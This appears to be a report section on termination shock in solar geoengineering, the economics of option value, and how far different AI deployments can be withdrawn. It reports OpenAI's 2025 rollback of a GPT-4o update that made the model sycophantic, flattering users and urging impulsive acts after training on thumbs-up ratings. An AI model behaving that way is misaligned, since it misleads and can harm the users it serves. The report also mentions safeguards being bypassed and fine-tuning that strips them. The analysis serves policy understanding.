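These speeds measure exposure and don't predict how many species would die out. Some species tolerate a wide range of temperatures, and others could survive by moving a short way uphill. The scenario assumes an extremely sudden stop but is otherwise fairly mild, since emissions are moderate and the particles offset only part of the warming.

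McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, tested a harsher case in which emissions were very high, the particles held the temperature roughly steady from 2035, and the programme stopped in 2060. In two runs of one model, the planet then warmed by 1.16 °C per decade for 20 years, about six times the observed rate since 1975. Summers over land warmed at 3.3 °C per decade in the first five years. Rainfall increased globally, but nearly half the land area became drier. Across a wider set of scenarios, the rate of warming depended mainly on the background level of greenhouse gases. Cutting emissions while a programme runs is therefore the most effective way to make it safer to stop.

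### How likely is a shock?

Studies like these show how bad a shock could be. Parker and Irvine complain that commentators have treated that severity as a measure of the risk. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so a terrorist attack or an earthquake would be unlikely to disable all of them. If another country kept spare aircraft, it would have months to take over.

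They also estimate that, if restarting the cooling cost 50 billion dollars in the first year, the world economy would have to shrink by more than 90% before that bill exceeded 1% of what the 20 largest economies still produced. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. A nuclear war or an exceptionally deadly pandemic might still stop the flights everywhere, and the rapid warming that followed would add to the devastation.

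A deliberate halt is also less likely than it seems, they argue, because opponents of a programme would usually prefer a slow wind-down. Similarly, they say, people who fought the construction of a nuclear power station would want it decommissioned safely, and few would welcome a meltdown. If several countries could keep the cooling going, anyone who wanted a sudden stop would have to force it on all of them.

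McSweeney (2018), in *Solar geoengineering*, collected other researchers' replies to Parker and Irvine, who had written that governments need only avoid "wanton irrationality". Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, answered that "unreasonable policy decisions are made all the time". Janos Pasztor, who ran an initiative on the governance of geoengineering, accepted that backup aircraft might be easy to build but expected that agreeing on how to use them would be a massive undertaking. Anthony Jones of the University of Exeter pointed out that the analysis left out a country or small group acting without global consent. Parker largely agreed with Jones's point, telling Gizmodo that a shock would be much more likely if one country started alone and immediately turned the cooling up high.

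Much of this disagreement is about which programme to imagine. Parker and Irvine describe a well-designed one but acknowledge that nobody can be sure of getting it. They cite New Orleans and Fukushima as places where people failed to protect critical infrastructure. Their argument is strong for accidents and local disasters but weaker for conflict between states, because the countries with spare aircraft might be the ones fighting. Backups would also make it harder for anyone the programme harms, such as a poor country with failing rains, to get the cooling stopped.

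*The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) weighs the danger of a halt against the benefits of cooling. In its model, cooling begins once warming reaches 2 °C and then has a 0.5% chance each year of ending permanently, which gives a 22% chance of a halt within 50 years and 39% within 100. A halt permanently reduces economic productivity, by 12.5% if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million, when the cooling masks about 1.5 °C of warming. The model still finds people better off with the cooling, partly because it avoids decades of damage before the masked warming becomes large. Cooling can leave people worse off if a halt is much more likely and does substantial damage even at moderate carbon dioxide levels.

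The 0.5% is an assumption, because nobody has run such a programme and measured how often it fails. The model also leaves out harm that the cooling might do while it runs, and including that harm would make the programme look worse. The model does include the effect of cooling on carbon taxes. Cooling lowers the tax a government would choose, so emissions rise, and a later halt is more dangerous because the cooling was offsetting more warming.

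### The ship-fuel cut of 2020

People have already ended a small amount of unintended cooling suddenly. Burning fuel that contains sulphur produces particles that brighten low clouds, so cargo ships had been slightly cooling the planet. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, cut the sulphur limit for most ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to reduce air pollution. These particles last only days in the lower atmosphere, so the cooling from the extra sulphur faded almost as soon as ships changed fuel.

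Scientists disagree about how much cooling was lost. The Royal Society cites one model's estimate of 0.13 watts per square metre. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, and colleagues have used satellite measurements of reflected sunlight to argue that the loss was about 0.5. In Caldeira and Myhrvold's median figures, each extra watt per square metre produces a little under 0.5 °C of warming in ten years. The lower estimate implies about 0.06 °C of warming in the first decade, well below Parker and Irvine's limit, and the higher one implies about 0.24 °C, slightly above it.

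Temperature records won't settle the matter soon. The Royal Society reports that, under the lower estimate, it would take more than a decade to distinguish the effect on temperature from natural variability, and about 30 years to detect the forcing itself. The case shows that countries can end a small amount of cooling at once without an obvious global crisis, but it provides little evidence about ending a programme large enough to mask a whole degree of warming.

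### Removing one degree of cooling

Suppose surfaces and particles have each been cooling the planet by 1 °C for so long that the oceans have fully adjusted. By Munday's figures, 5 million square kilometres of surfaces would offset about 1 watt per square metre, roughly enough for 1 °C of cooling. If every surface vanished in a day, the forcing would vanish too, whereas if the flights stopped, the particles would fade with an e-folding time of about one year.

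The table shows how much of the masked warming would have returned, excluding any new warming from continued emissions. It applies R(t) to both cases, and adds cases in which the surfaces are cleared steadily over ten years or either method is phased out steadily over 50 years.

| Time after the stop begins | Surfaces vanish in a day | Particles fade | Surfaces cleared over 10 years | Either method phased out over 50 years |
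|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.15 °C | 0.03 °C | under 0.01 °C | under 0.01 °C |
| 1 year | 0.23 °C | 0.10 °C | 0.01 °C | under 0.01 °C |
| 2 years | 0.32 °C | 0.22 °C | 0.04 °C | 0.01 °C |
| 5 years | 0.44 °C | 0.41 °C | 0.16 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 10 years | 0.54 °C | 0.52 °C | 0.41 °C | 0.08 °C |

If the surfaces are removed overnight, the first 0.2 °C of warming returns in about nine months. With particles, it takes about 22 months after the flights stop, which gives governments roughly a year longer to notice the problem, agree on a response and restart the cooling. If nobody restarts it, the warming after ten years is almost the same in both cases and far exceeds the limit of 0.2 °C per decade.

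This comparison is an inference from the physics, and no climate model has produced these numbers for surfaces. Parker and Irvine support it indirectly in their discussion of brightening clouds over the sea. That cooling would fade within days of a halt, so they expect a shorter period for a safe restart, perhaps only weeks. The curve is least reliable in the first year, because it is based on yearly averages and the models disagree widely about the fast part of the response. Parker and Irvine cite finer calculations in which 7% of the warming returns within a month, about twice what the curve gives.

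In practice, surfaces are very unlikely to vanish in a day, because no storm or attack could destroy millions of square kilometres of them across dozens of countries, and crews would need years to take them down. This slowness is a drawback when people want to end a side effect, but it protects against termination shock. Remotely switched surfaces are the exception, because a software fault or a cyberattack could turn off a whole network at once, although the operators might be able to turn it back on.

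Abandoning ordinary surfaces could still end the cooling too quickly. If they last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, as before, they would all be gone in 20 years, which is the rate that Parker and Irvine describe as dangerously fast. A 50-year phase-out would retire about 100,000 square kilometres a year, but 250,000 would wear out each year at first. Owners would therefore have to keep replacing about 60% of the worn-out surfaces in the early years of the phase-out.

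A slow phase-out also prolongs whatever harm made people want to stop. If 1 °C of cooling were weakening a monsoon and governments phased it out over 50 years, 80% of the cooling material would still be in place after ten years. Parker and Irvine suggest changing the particles or where aircraft release them, or switching to another method, so that the cooling continues without the harm. If none of these worked, governments would have to choose between decades more of a weakened monsoon and rapid global warming.

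## When the ability to undo a choice is worth paying for

A government facing that choice would gain little from being able to remove its cooling system. Removability is worth more in milder cases, but it usually means giving up some money, speed or performance. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests and a ring road began to work out how much the ability to undo a choice is worth.

### Option value

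Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to loggers. They can preserve it now and still allow logging later, but if they clear it, nobody alive today will see it grow back. They don't yet know how much people will value the forest in future, but they will learn more over time. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average results of logging and preservation. Arrow and Fisher argued that it should also subtract a loss from the expected benefits of logging, because logging destroys the chance to act on what the authorities learn later.

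Option value is the extra value a choice has because people can change it once they know more. Many environmental economists call this "quasi-option value" because some of them use "option value" for a different idea. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying plans for a Paris ring road that threatened public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions more often than they should. This holds even for planners who care only about the average result, so the case for keeping options open doesn't depend on disliking risk.

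Fisher later listed three conditions, quoted in Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. If any one of these conditions fails, the option value disappears. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), Pindyck imagines a government that knows exactly what a wilderness and a ski resort would each be worth in each of the next 200 years. It can add up the yearly values and build the resort if the resort's total is higher. It will learn nothing later that would make it regret the decision, so it doesn't matter that the decision is permanent.

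### An example over two periods

Suppose an operator can deploy a technology in a permanent version or a removable one, as when a developer either publishes an AI model or keeps it on its own computers. The technology has a 0.8 probability of being benign and a 0.2 probability of being harmful, and the first period of use will reveal which. The permanent version gains 10 in each period if benign and loses 30 in each period if harmful. The removable version gains only 8 in each period if benign, because keeping control of it reduces the benefit. If it is harmful, it loses 30 in the first period and the operator withdraws it before the second. These numbers are illustrative.

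permanent = 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4

removable = 0.8 × (8 + 8) − 0.2 × 30 = 6.8

The removable version's lower earnings cost the operator 3.2 on average, but the chance to withdraw saves 6, so the removable version is ahead by 2.8. If its earnings fell to 6.25 a period, the two versions would be equally good.

An analyst who used averages throughout would make the mistake Henry identified. The removable version's average return in its first period is 0.4, against 2 for the permanent one. Doubling both gives 0.8 against 4, which makes the permanent version seem far better. But the doubling is wrong for the removable version, because the operator will not run it for a second period if it turns out to be harmful.

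The advantage also depends on how likely harm is. If the probability of harm is below about 12%, the permanent version is better. If the possible loss were 300 a period instead of 30, that threshold would fall to about 1.3%. The removable version can therefore be better even when harm is unlikely, provided the harm would be large enough.

If the first period revealed nothing, the operator would have no reason to withdraw the removable version, which would be worth 0.8 over both periods. The operator would have given up 3.2 in earnings for an ability it had no grounds to use. The value of being able to withdraw therefore depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone goes ahead. In the example, an operator learning that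 way could deploy nothing in the first period, then deploy the permanent version if the news is good. That is worth 8, more than the operator can expect from choosing either version at once and sticking with it.

The operator can do slightly better by running the removable version for one period as a trial, then switching to the permanent version if the technology proves benign. This is worth 0.4 + 8 = 8.4, only 0.4 more than waiting for information that would arrive anyway. But if people can learn only by deploying the technology, waiting is worth only 2. The operator's best choice without a removable version would then be to deploy the permanent one at once, which is worth 4, so the trial adds 4.4. Removability is therefore worth most at the start, and there is little reason to keep giving anything up for it once the operator has nothing important left to learn.

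People can learn some things about planetary cooling from climate models without deploying it, but they would discover many of its side effects only by deploying it at scale. Learning by doing can also favour the riskier choice. Pindyck describes a model by David Kelly and Charles Kolstad in which the prospect of learning can justify higher greenhouse gas emissions now, because a larger change in the atmosphere reveals more about how the climate responds.

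### When waiting does lasting damage

Arrow and Fisher's authorities lose little by leaving the forest alone for a few years, but delay often has irreversible effects of its own. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses a conflict of this kind in climate policy. Governments that expect to learn more might emit less today in case the damage proves irreversible, but they might also invest less in pollution control because they can't get the money back if the equipment proves unnecessary.

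Pindyck explains the two effects by asking what a government might later regret. Suppose a pollutant stays in the air for centuries. If it turns out to be milder than expected, the government can relax its limits, but if it turns out to be worse, the government can't undo past emissions, so it should allow less pollution now. Now suppose the pollutant disappears quickly, but the equipment that controls it lasts for decades. If the pollutant turns out to be milder than expected, companies will have paid for equipment that nobody needed, so the government should require less of it now.

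Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how much the second effect could matter. In the simplest version, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and a government can pay once to end emissions for good. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should act as soon as the harm avoided is worth the cost. When it also counts the value of waiting, the harm has to be larger by a factor of

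γ ÷ (γ − 1), where ½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ = i

Here i is the discount rate, α is the trend in the harm, σ measures its random movement over a year, and γ is the positive solution of the equation. With a discount rate of 4% and no trend, random movements of 10% a year multiply the threshold by 1.4, and movements of 20% double it. The government waits because acting commits it to the whole cost, while waiting another month adds only a month's pollution.

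The threshold for acting is lower when the pollution lasts longer. In one of Pindyck's examples, where the size of the pollution stock is uncertain, the government should act when the stock reaches 6.7 million tons if none of it decays, but wait until 13.1 million tons if 2% decays each year. Pindyck concedes that treating all the costs of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

In Kolstad's two-period analysis, the balance depends on how quickly the gases decay and the equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of the cuts. In a second Kolstad model, built on a well-known simulation of the climate and the economy, only the irreversibility of investing in equipment mattered, because warming was slow enough for people to correct a mistake by emitting slightly less later. Sims also notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility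 is often the larger of the two.

Possible catastrophes can also change the result, in either direction. In one model that Pindyck reviews, people should pollute more now if disaster strikes at random regardless of pollution, because restraint won't prevent it, but they should pollute less if the risk rises steeply with pollution. In another model, pollution has a critical level that nobody can locate in advance, and the best policy is very cautious. Pindyck concluded in 2006 that research had not settled whether uncertainty called for deep cuts at once or a slower start. Richard Posner, an American judge whom Sunstein discusses, was more confident, and compared early cuts to buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later.

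The general theorem is most secure when the choice is between doing something completely and not doing it at all, and less so when people can choose any amount and the benefits don't rise in proportion to that amount. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption over time.

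This matters for Munday's preference for surfaces, because a removable method that takes longer to build delays cooling while greenhouse gases accumulate and species that can't stand the heat die out. In the two-period example, if the removable version isn't ready until the second period and nobody learns anything in the meantime, it is worth 0.4, a tenth of the value of the permanent version. Mark Lawrence's doubt that surfaces could cover enough ground in time is therefore an objection to accepting a delay for the sake of removability, even if every panel would come off easily.

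Sunstein adds that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it, as when a slower start to cooling leaves farmers in hot countries exposed for longer. He also notes that people are sometimes better off without flexibility, as Ulysses was when he had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A cooling programme that one government can stop overnight is easier to stop for a bad reason, and the resulting warming would affect everyone.

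### Which lasting changes count

In one sense every act is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein's example is a man who plays tennis instead of working and cannot get that afternoon back. If that justified special caution, it would justify equal caution about every act, including taking precautions. Sunstein therefore reserves special caution for irreversible changes that are for the worse and reasonably large. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but does not call for a special policy.

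By the same reasoning, a technology's lasting benefits are no reason to object to it. If an AI model finds a security flaw and engineers repair it, the repair outlasts the model, and nobody would want to undo it. The argument for AI deployments that people can roll back cleanly should therefore concern only lasting harm. This narrower argument is still hard to apply, because people often can't tell at the start which lasting changes they will regret.

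Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each only describes a change or also judges it. A physicist can call the mixing of milk into tea irreversible without judging it bad. Doctors who speak of irreversible damage have already judged it bad for the patient. Economists usually mean that someone has spent money and can't recover it.

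In the economic sense, Munday's surfaces are probably less reversible than stratospheric particles. Nobody can resell paint that is already on a roof, so most of the money would be lost even if workers removed everything the next day. Much of the cost of an aerosol programme would be yearly spending on materials and flights, which would end with the programme, although specialised aircraft might be hard to sell. A finance ministry and an ecologist could reasonably disagree about which method is easier to undo.

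Some losses are also hard to express in money. Sunstein argues that people who call an extinction irreversible often mean that nothing could replace the species. People still trade irreplaceable things against others, so the species isn't infinitely valuable. A calculation can therefore use a figure such as −30 for its loss, but the figure doesn't imply that anyone could repay that loss.

Scientists seldom explain what they mean by "reversible" or "irreversible". Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that make substantial use of either idea and found that about three quarters give no definition. Some articles call a change irreversible only if nothing could ever undo it, as with extinction. Others mean that it will not reverse within a period that matters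 to people. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000. Whether a change is reversible also depends on who has to undo it, since a rich city may be able to clean up polluted soil that a farming village would have to abandon.

### When removal is imperfect

The figure of 6.8 assumes that withdrawal is certain, costs nothing and ends all the harm. Relaxing these assumptions brings in Residue, Rebound and Lock-in. Let r be the share of the harm that persists in the second period after removal. Let c be the cost of removal, including both the work and any Rebound. If the operator always withdraws a harmful deployment, then

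value of the removable version = 6.8 − 6r − 0.2c

The removal cost has a small coefficient because the operator pays it only if the technology is harmful, which has a probability of 0.2. If 30% of the harm persists and removal costs 5, the value of the removable version falls to 4, the same as the permanent version.

Now let q be the chance that someone carries out the removal when the technology is harmful. If nobody does, the full loss continues through the second period. The general formula is

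value of the removable version = 0.8 + q × (6 − 6r − 0.2c)

If removal is clean and free, the removable version is worth more than 4 only if q exceeds about 0.53. The table gives other combinations.

| Share of harm that persists (r) | Cost of removal (c) | Chance of removal (q) | Value, against 4 for the permanent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5.8 |
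| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Several moderate weaknesses can combine to make the removable version worth less than the permanent one. This happens, for example, if removal would end 80% of the harm, cost 3 and have a 70% chance of happening. These weaknesses are also likely to occur together, because an operator will be less willing to carry out a removal that is expensive and leaves much of the harm in place. For a hosted AI model, r might include faults in software it had already written, c might include disruption at a hospital that relied on it, and q might depend on the provider's willingness to give up the income.

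If c is greater than 30 × (1 − r), removing the technology does more damage than leaving it alone. An operator who understood this would keep it running, so the ability to withdraw it would be worth nothing. Suddenly ending a degree of cooling could easily meet this condition.

Governments could avoid the shock by phasing the cooling out, but that raises r. Suppose they remove it at a steady rate over the whole second period, and the side effects shrink in proportion to the cooling. On average half the harm persists, so r is 0.5 and the value is 3.8, which is below 4 even before subtracting the cost of removal.

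The choice of timescale matters just as much. Suppose a harm shrinks in proportion to the particles in the stratosphere, which have an e-folding time of one year. If the second period lasts one year, an average of 63% of the particles remain aloft during it, and the value is 3.0. If it lasts ten years, the average is 10% and the value is 6.2. The same particles could therefore seem too persistent to a farmer planning next year's crop but acceptably short-lived to a government planning for the next decade.

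### Harm that people notice late

The example so far assumes that any harm shows up within one period. For a regional effect of solar geoengineering, that period might have to last decades, because natural variability can hide the effect, as it did in the Beijing simulations.

Late detection lowers q because someone has to notice the harm before anyone can act on it. If there is a 70% chance of noticing in time and a 70% chance that the people in charge then act, q is only 0.49, which is below the minimum of 0.53.

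Natural variability can also produce false alarms. If f is the chance that the operator withdraws a benign technology by mistake, a removable version with no Residue or removal cost is worth

0.8 + 6q − 6.4f

With q at 0.8 and f at 0.3, this comes to 3.7. People might mistake a run of warm years for failure and demand an end to a programme that was working, and removability would make it easier to act on that mistake.

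A long delay in detecting harm weakens the case for removability less if the technology would otherwise have run for much longer. Suppose it would run for N periods if benign, and the operator needs d periods to discover a harm and end it completely. The removable version is then worth 6.4N − 6d and the permanent one 2N. If each period is a year and d is 20, a technology meant to run for 50 years is worth 200 if removable and 100 if permanent. A technology meant to run for 25 years is worth 40 if removable and 50 if permanent. These figures leave out Residue and the cost of removal, both of which tend to grow while the harm goes unnoticed.

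Operators can shorten the delay by acting on weaker evidence. In the two-period example, the probability of harm starts at 20%. If withdrawal is clean and free, the operator should withdraw as soon as that probability rises above 21%, so a little bad news is enough. If 30% of the harm would persist and removal would cost 5 even after a false alarm, the operator should wait until the probability reaches 45%. Easy removal is therefore useful partly because it lets people stop before they are sure. Much of that benefit disappears if a government insists on the confidence scientists usually want before announcing an effect.

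Acting early doesn't help if the damage is already on its way. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model experiments in which raising something, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, to an untried level may cause a catastrophe after a random delay, so a catastrophe may already be under way because of something people did years earlier. For harms of this kind, r could be close to 1 even if workers removed every panel or engineers deleted every copy of a model.

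In Liski and Salanié's model, the best policy depends on how much of this hidden risk past experiments have left behind, and it can involve stopping an experiment and resuming it later. A pause gives delayed harm time to appear, and each year without harm makes it less likely that any is still to come. An operator expanding in steps could therefore pause at each new level. With planetary cooling, each pause might have to last decades for regional effects to show, and the warming that the programme was meant to offset would keep growing unless emissions had stopped.

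## Which AI deployments can be withdrawn, and how

Withdrawing an AI model means getting everyone who runs it to stop. That is easy while one company holds every copy of the model's weights (its parameters), and it gets harder as other people obtain copies. The table ranks five kinds of deployment by how completely the model can be withdrawn.

| Deployment | Who can switch it off | What withdrawal involves | How long it takes | Copies that survive |
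|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Refusing requests, or sending them to another version | Hours to about a day | The provider's stored copy |
| Model inside other firms' products | The provider, or a cloud company that runs the model | The same, but each firm also needs a substitute | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Stored copies at the provider and perhaps the cloud company |
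| Copy on customers' own machines | Each customer | Each customer deletes or replaces its copy | As long as the slowest customer takes | Any copy that a customer keeps |
| Open-weight release | Each person who has a copy | The developer can only stop distributing the model | No end date | All downloaded copies and altered versions |
| Stolen or imitated model | The thief or imitator | The original developer can't do it | No end date | The stolen copy or the imitation |

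### Hosted models

A provider that finds a problem with a model can restrict its use without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, filtering its outputs and forbidding some uses. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, journalists discover that political agitators are using a company's model to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of requests that customers can make per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy firms.

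Narrow measures like these work only if the provider can tell the relevant users apart. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

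The shutdown was fast, but it may not have made much capability unavailable. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Still, withdrawing a model prevents misuse only to the extent that people can't get the same help elsewhere.

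### How a rollback works

Providers can often replace a faulty version instead of switching the whole model off. The procedure comes from ordinary software engineering:

1. Engineers keep the old version, with its settings, in a form they can run again at short notice.
2. They move traffic to the new version in stages. A load balancer, a program that distributes requests among computers, sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. If nothing goes wrong, the engineers raise the share.
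3. They monitor the new version for errors, slow responses and complaints.
4. If it fails, the load balancer sends requests back to the old version. Software can trigger this automatically for a clear failure, such as a crash, while people decide about anything less obvious.

The return also has to happen gradually, because a sudden rush of requests could overwhelm the computers running the old version.

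In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This reduced the problem without replacing the model.

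The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday that paying users would follow later that day. The rollback took only one of the episode's roughly five days, and OpenAI spent most of the rest discovering that there was a problem.

OpenAI had missed the problem before launch for several reasons. It trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

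OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a staged release of the kind described above, and it missed the sycophancy because people tend to like flattery. A staged release gives little protection against a fault that the monitoring records as a success.

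OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the quantitative results are good. It also planned an extra trial stage with volunteers in some cases. These changes should speed up detection, which was the slow part.

### Other firms' products and customers' own machines

Many people use a model through another company's product. If the product sends each request to the provider's computers, the provider can withdraw the model at any moment, and the product stops working properly unless its maker has a substitute. The maker normally has time to find one. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to the model fail. On 30 September 2026, for example, it warned developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and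 it did so on 30 November.

Some cloud companies run Anthropic's models themselves and set their own retirement dates, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service and Google does for some customers. A model can therefore disappear from Anthropic's own platform while customers elsewhere still use it. A model can also return to some platforms before others. When Fable 5 came back, it was available first in Anthropic's own products, and the company still had to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

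O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or withdraw a model, and agree on fallback systems with customers before anything goes wrong. They also advise developers to be careful with partners that have access to the weights, because a partner with its own copy could keep running the model.

A hospital or bank may want a copy of an AI model on its own machines so that sensitive data never leaves the building. If the copy is supplied under a private licence, the provider knows who has it and can require its deletion by contract. But the customer has to delete it, and the provider may have no way to check. Software that needs the provider's approval each time it starts would solve this, but the customer would lose the independence it wanted, and the software wouldn't suit a site without a reliable internet connection.

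Repairs face the same obstacle. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a host can fix a closed model for everyone at once, whereas an update to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers adopt it. Similarly, an update helps a private copy only if the owner who controls it installs the update.

### Open-weight releases

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download this model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If OpenAI found a similar fault in it, the company could publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one. The old model would then be harder to find, but anyone with a copy could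 keep using and sharing it.

Users can also change a published model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. People can share each altered version separately from the original, so a complete recall would have to include models that the original developer did not make and may not know about.

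A developer that hosts a model can still release the weights later, but can't withdraw them after release. Option value is therefore a reason to start with the hosted version. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access first, watches for unexpected uses, and then decides whether to release the weights. This strategy did best in the two-period example.

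The trial is less informative for AI than the example implies, because developers can't learn from a hosted trial what people will do once they can remove the safeguards. Developers can partly make up for this by tampering with the model themselves before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so withholding this one would not have kept that knowledge out of reach.

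### Stolen and imitated models

A provider can lose control of a hosted model without publishing it, because someone could steal the weights. The thief could then run the model privately or release it to everyone, and switching off the provider's own service would not affect the stolen copy.

An imitator can imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts chosen to exercise a particular skill, such as writing code, records the responses, and trains its own model to respond similarly. It can also have the stronger model grade the new model's answers and use the grades as a reward signal. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

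Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is valuable for training a model to reason.

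Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and signs of the infrastructure behind them, with some confirmation from other firms. If the account is right, withdrawing Claude would have stopped the companies from collecting more responses, but they would have kept those they already had and any model they had trained on them.

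An imitation is also imperfect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that distillation couldn't give China abilities equal to those of the best American models, though it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of them. An imitation may also lack the original's safeguards, so it can be more dangerous in some uses even if it is weaker.

### The dispute over open weights

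Amodei was responding to a public argument about whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the argument began when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it.

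The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that closed models are dangerous too, because if a few companies hold all the advanced models, a breach or hidden fault at one company affects everyone who relies on it. It says open weights let outsiders look for such faults, give defenders against cyberattacks tools as good as the attackers', and let customers adapt a model to their needs without depending on one supplier.

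Customers had just experienced that dependence in the Fable 5 shutdown, when they lost the model overnight because of a dispute between its provider and a government. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, and Constantin (2026) argued in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic had made the same case on its own behalf in June.

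In his reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they give customers more control. He disagreed with the letter about the dangerous ones. The letter assumes that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers, but Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. In biology, for instance, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

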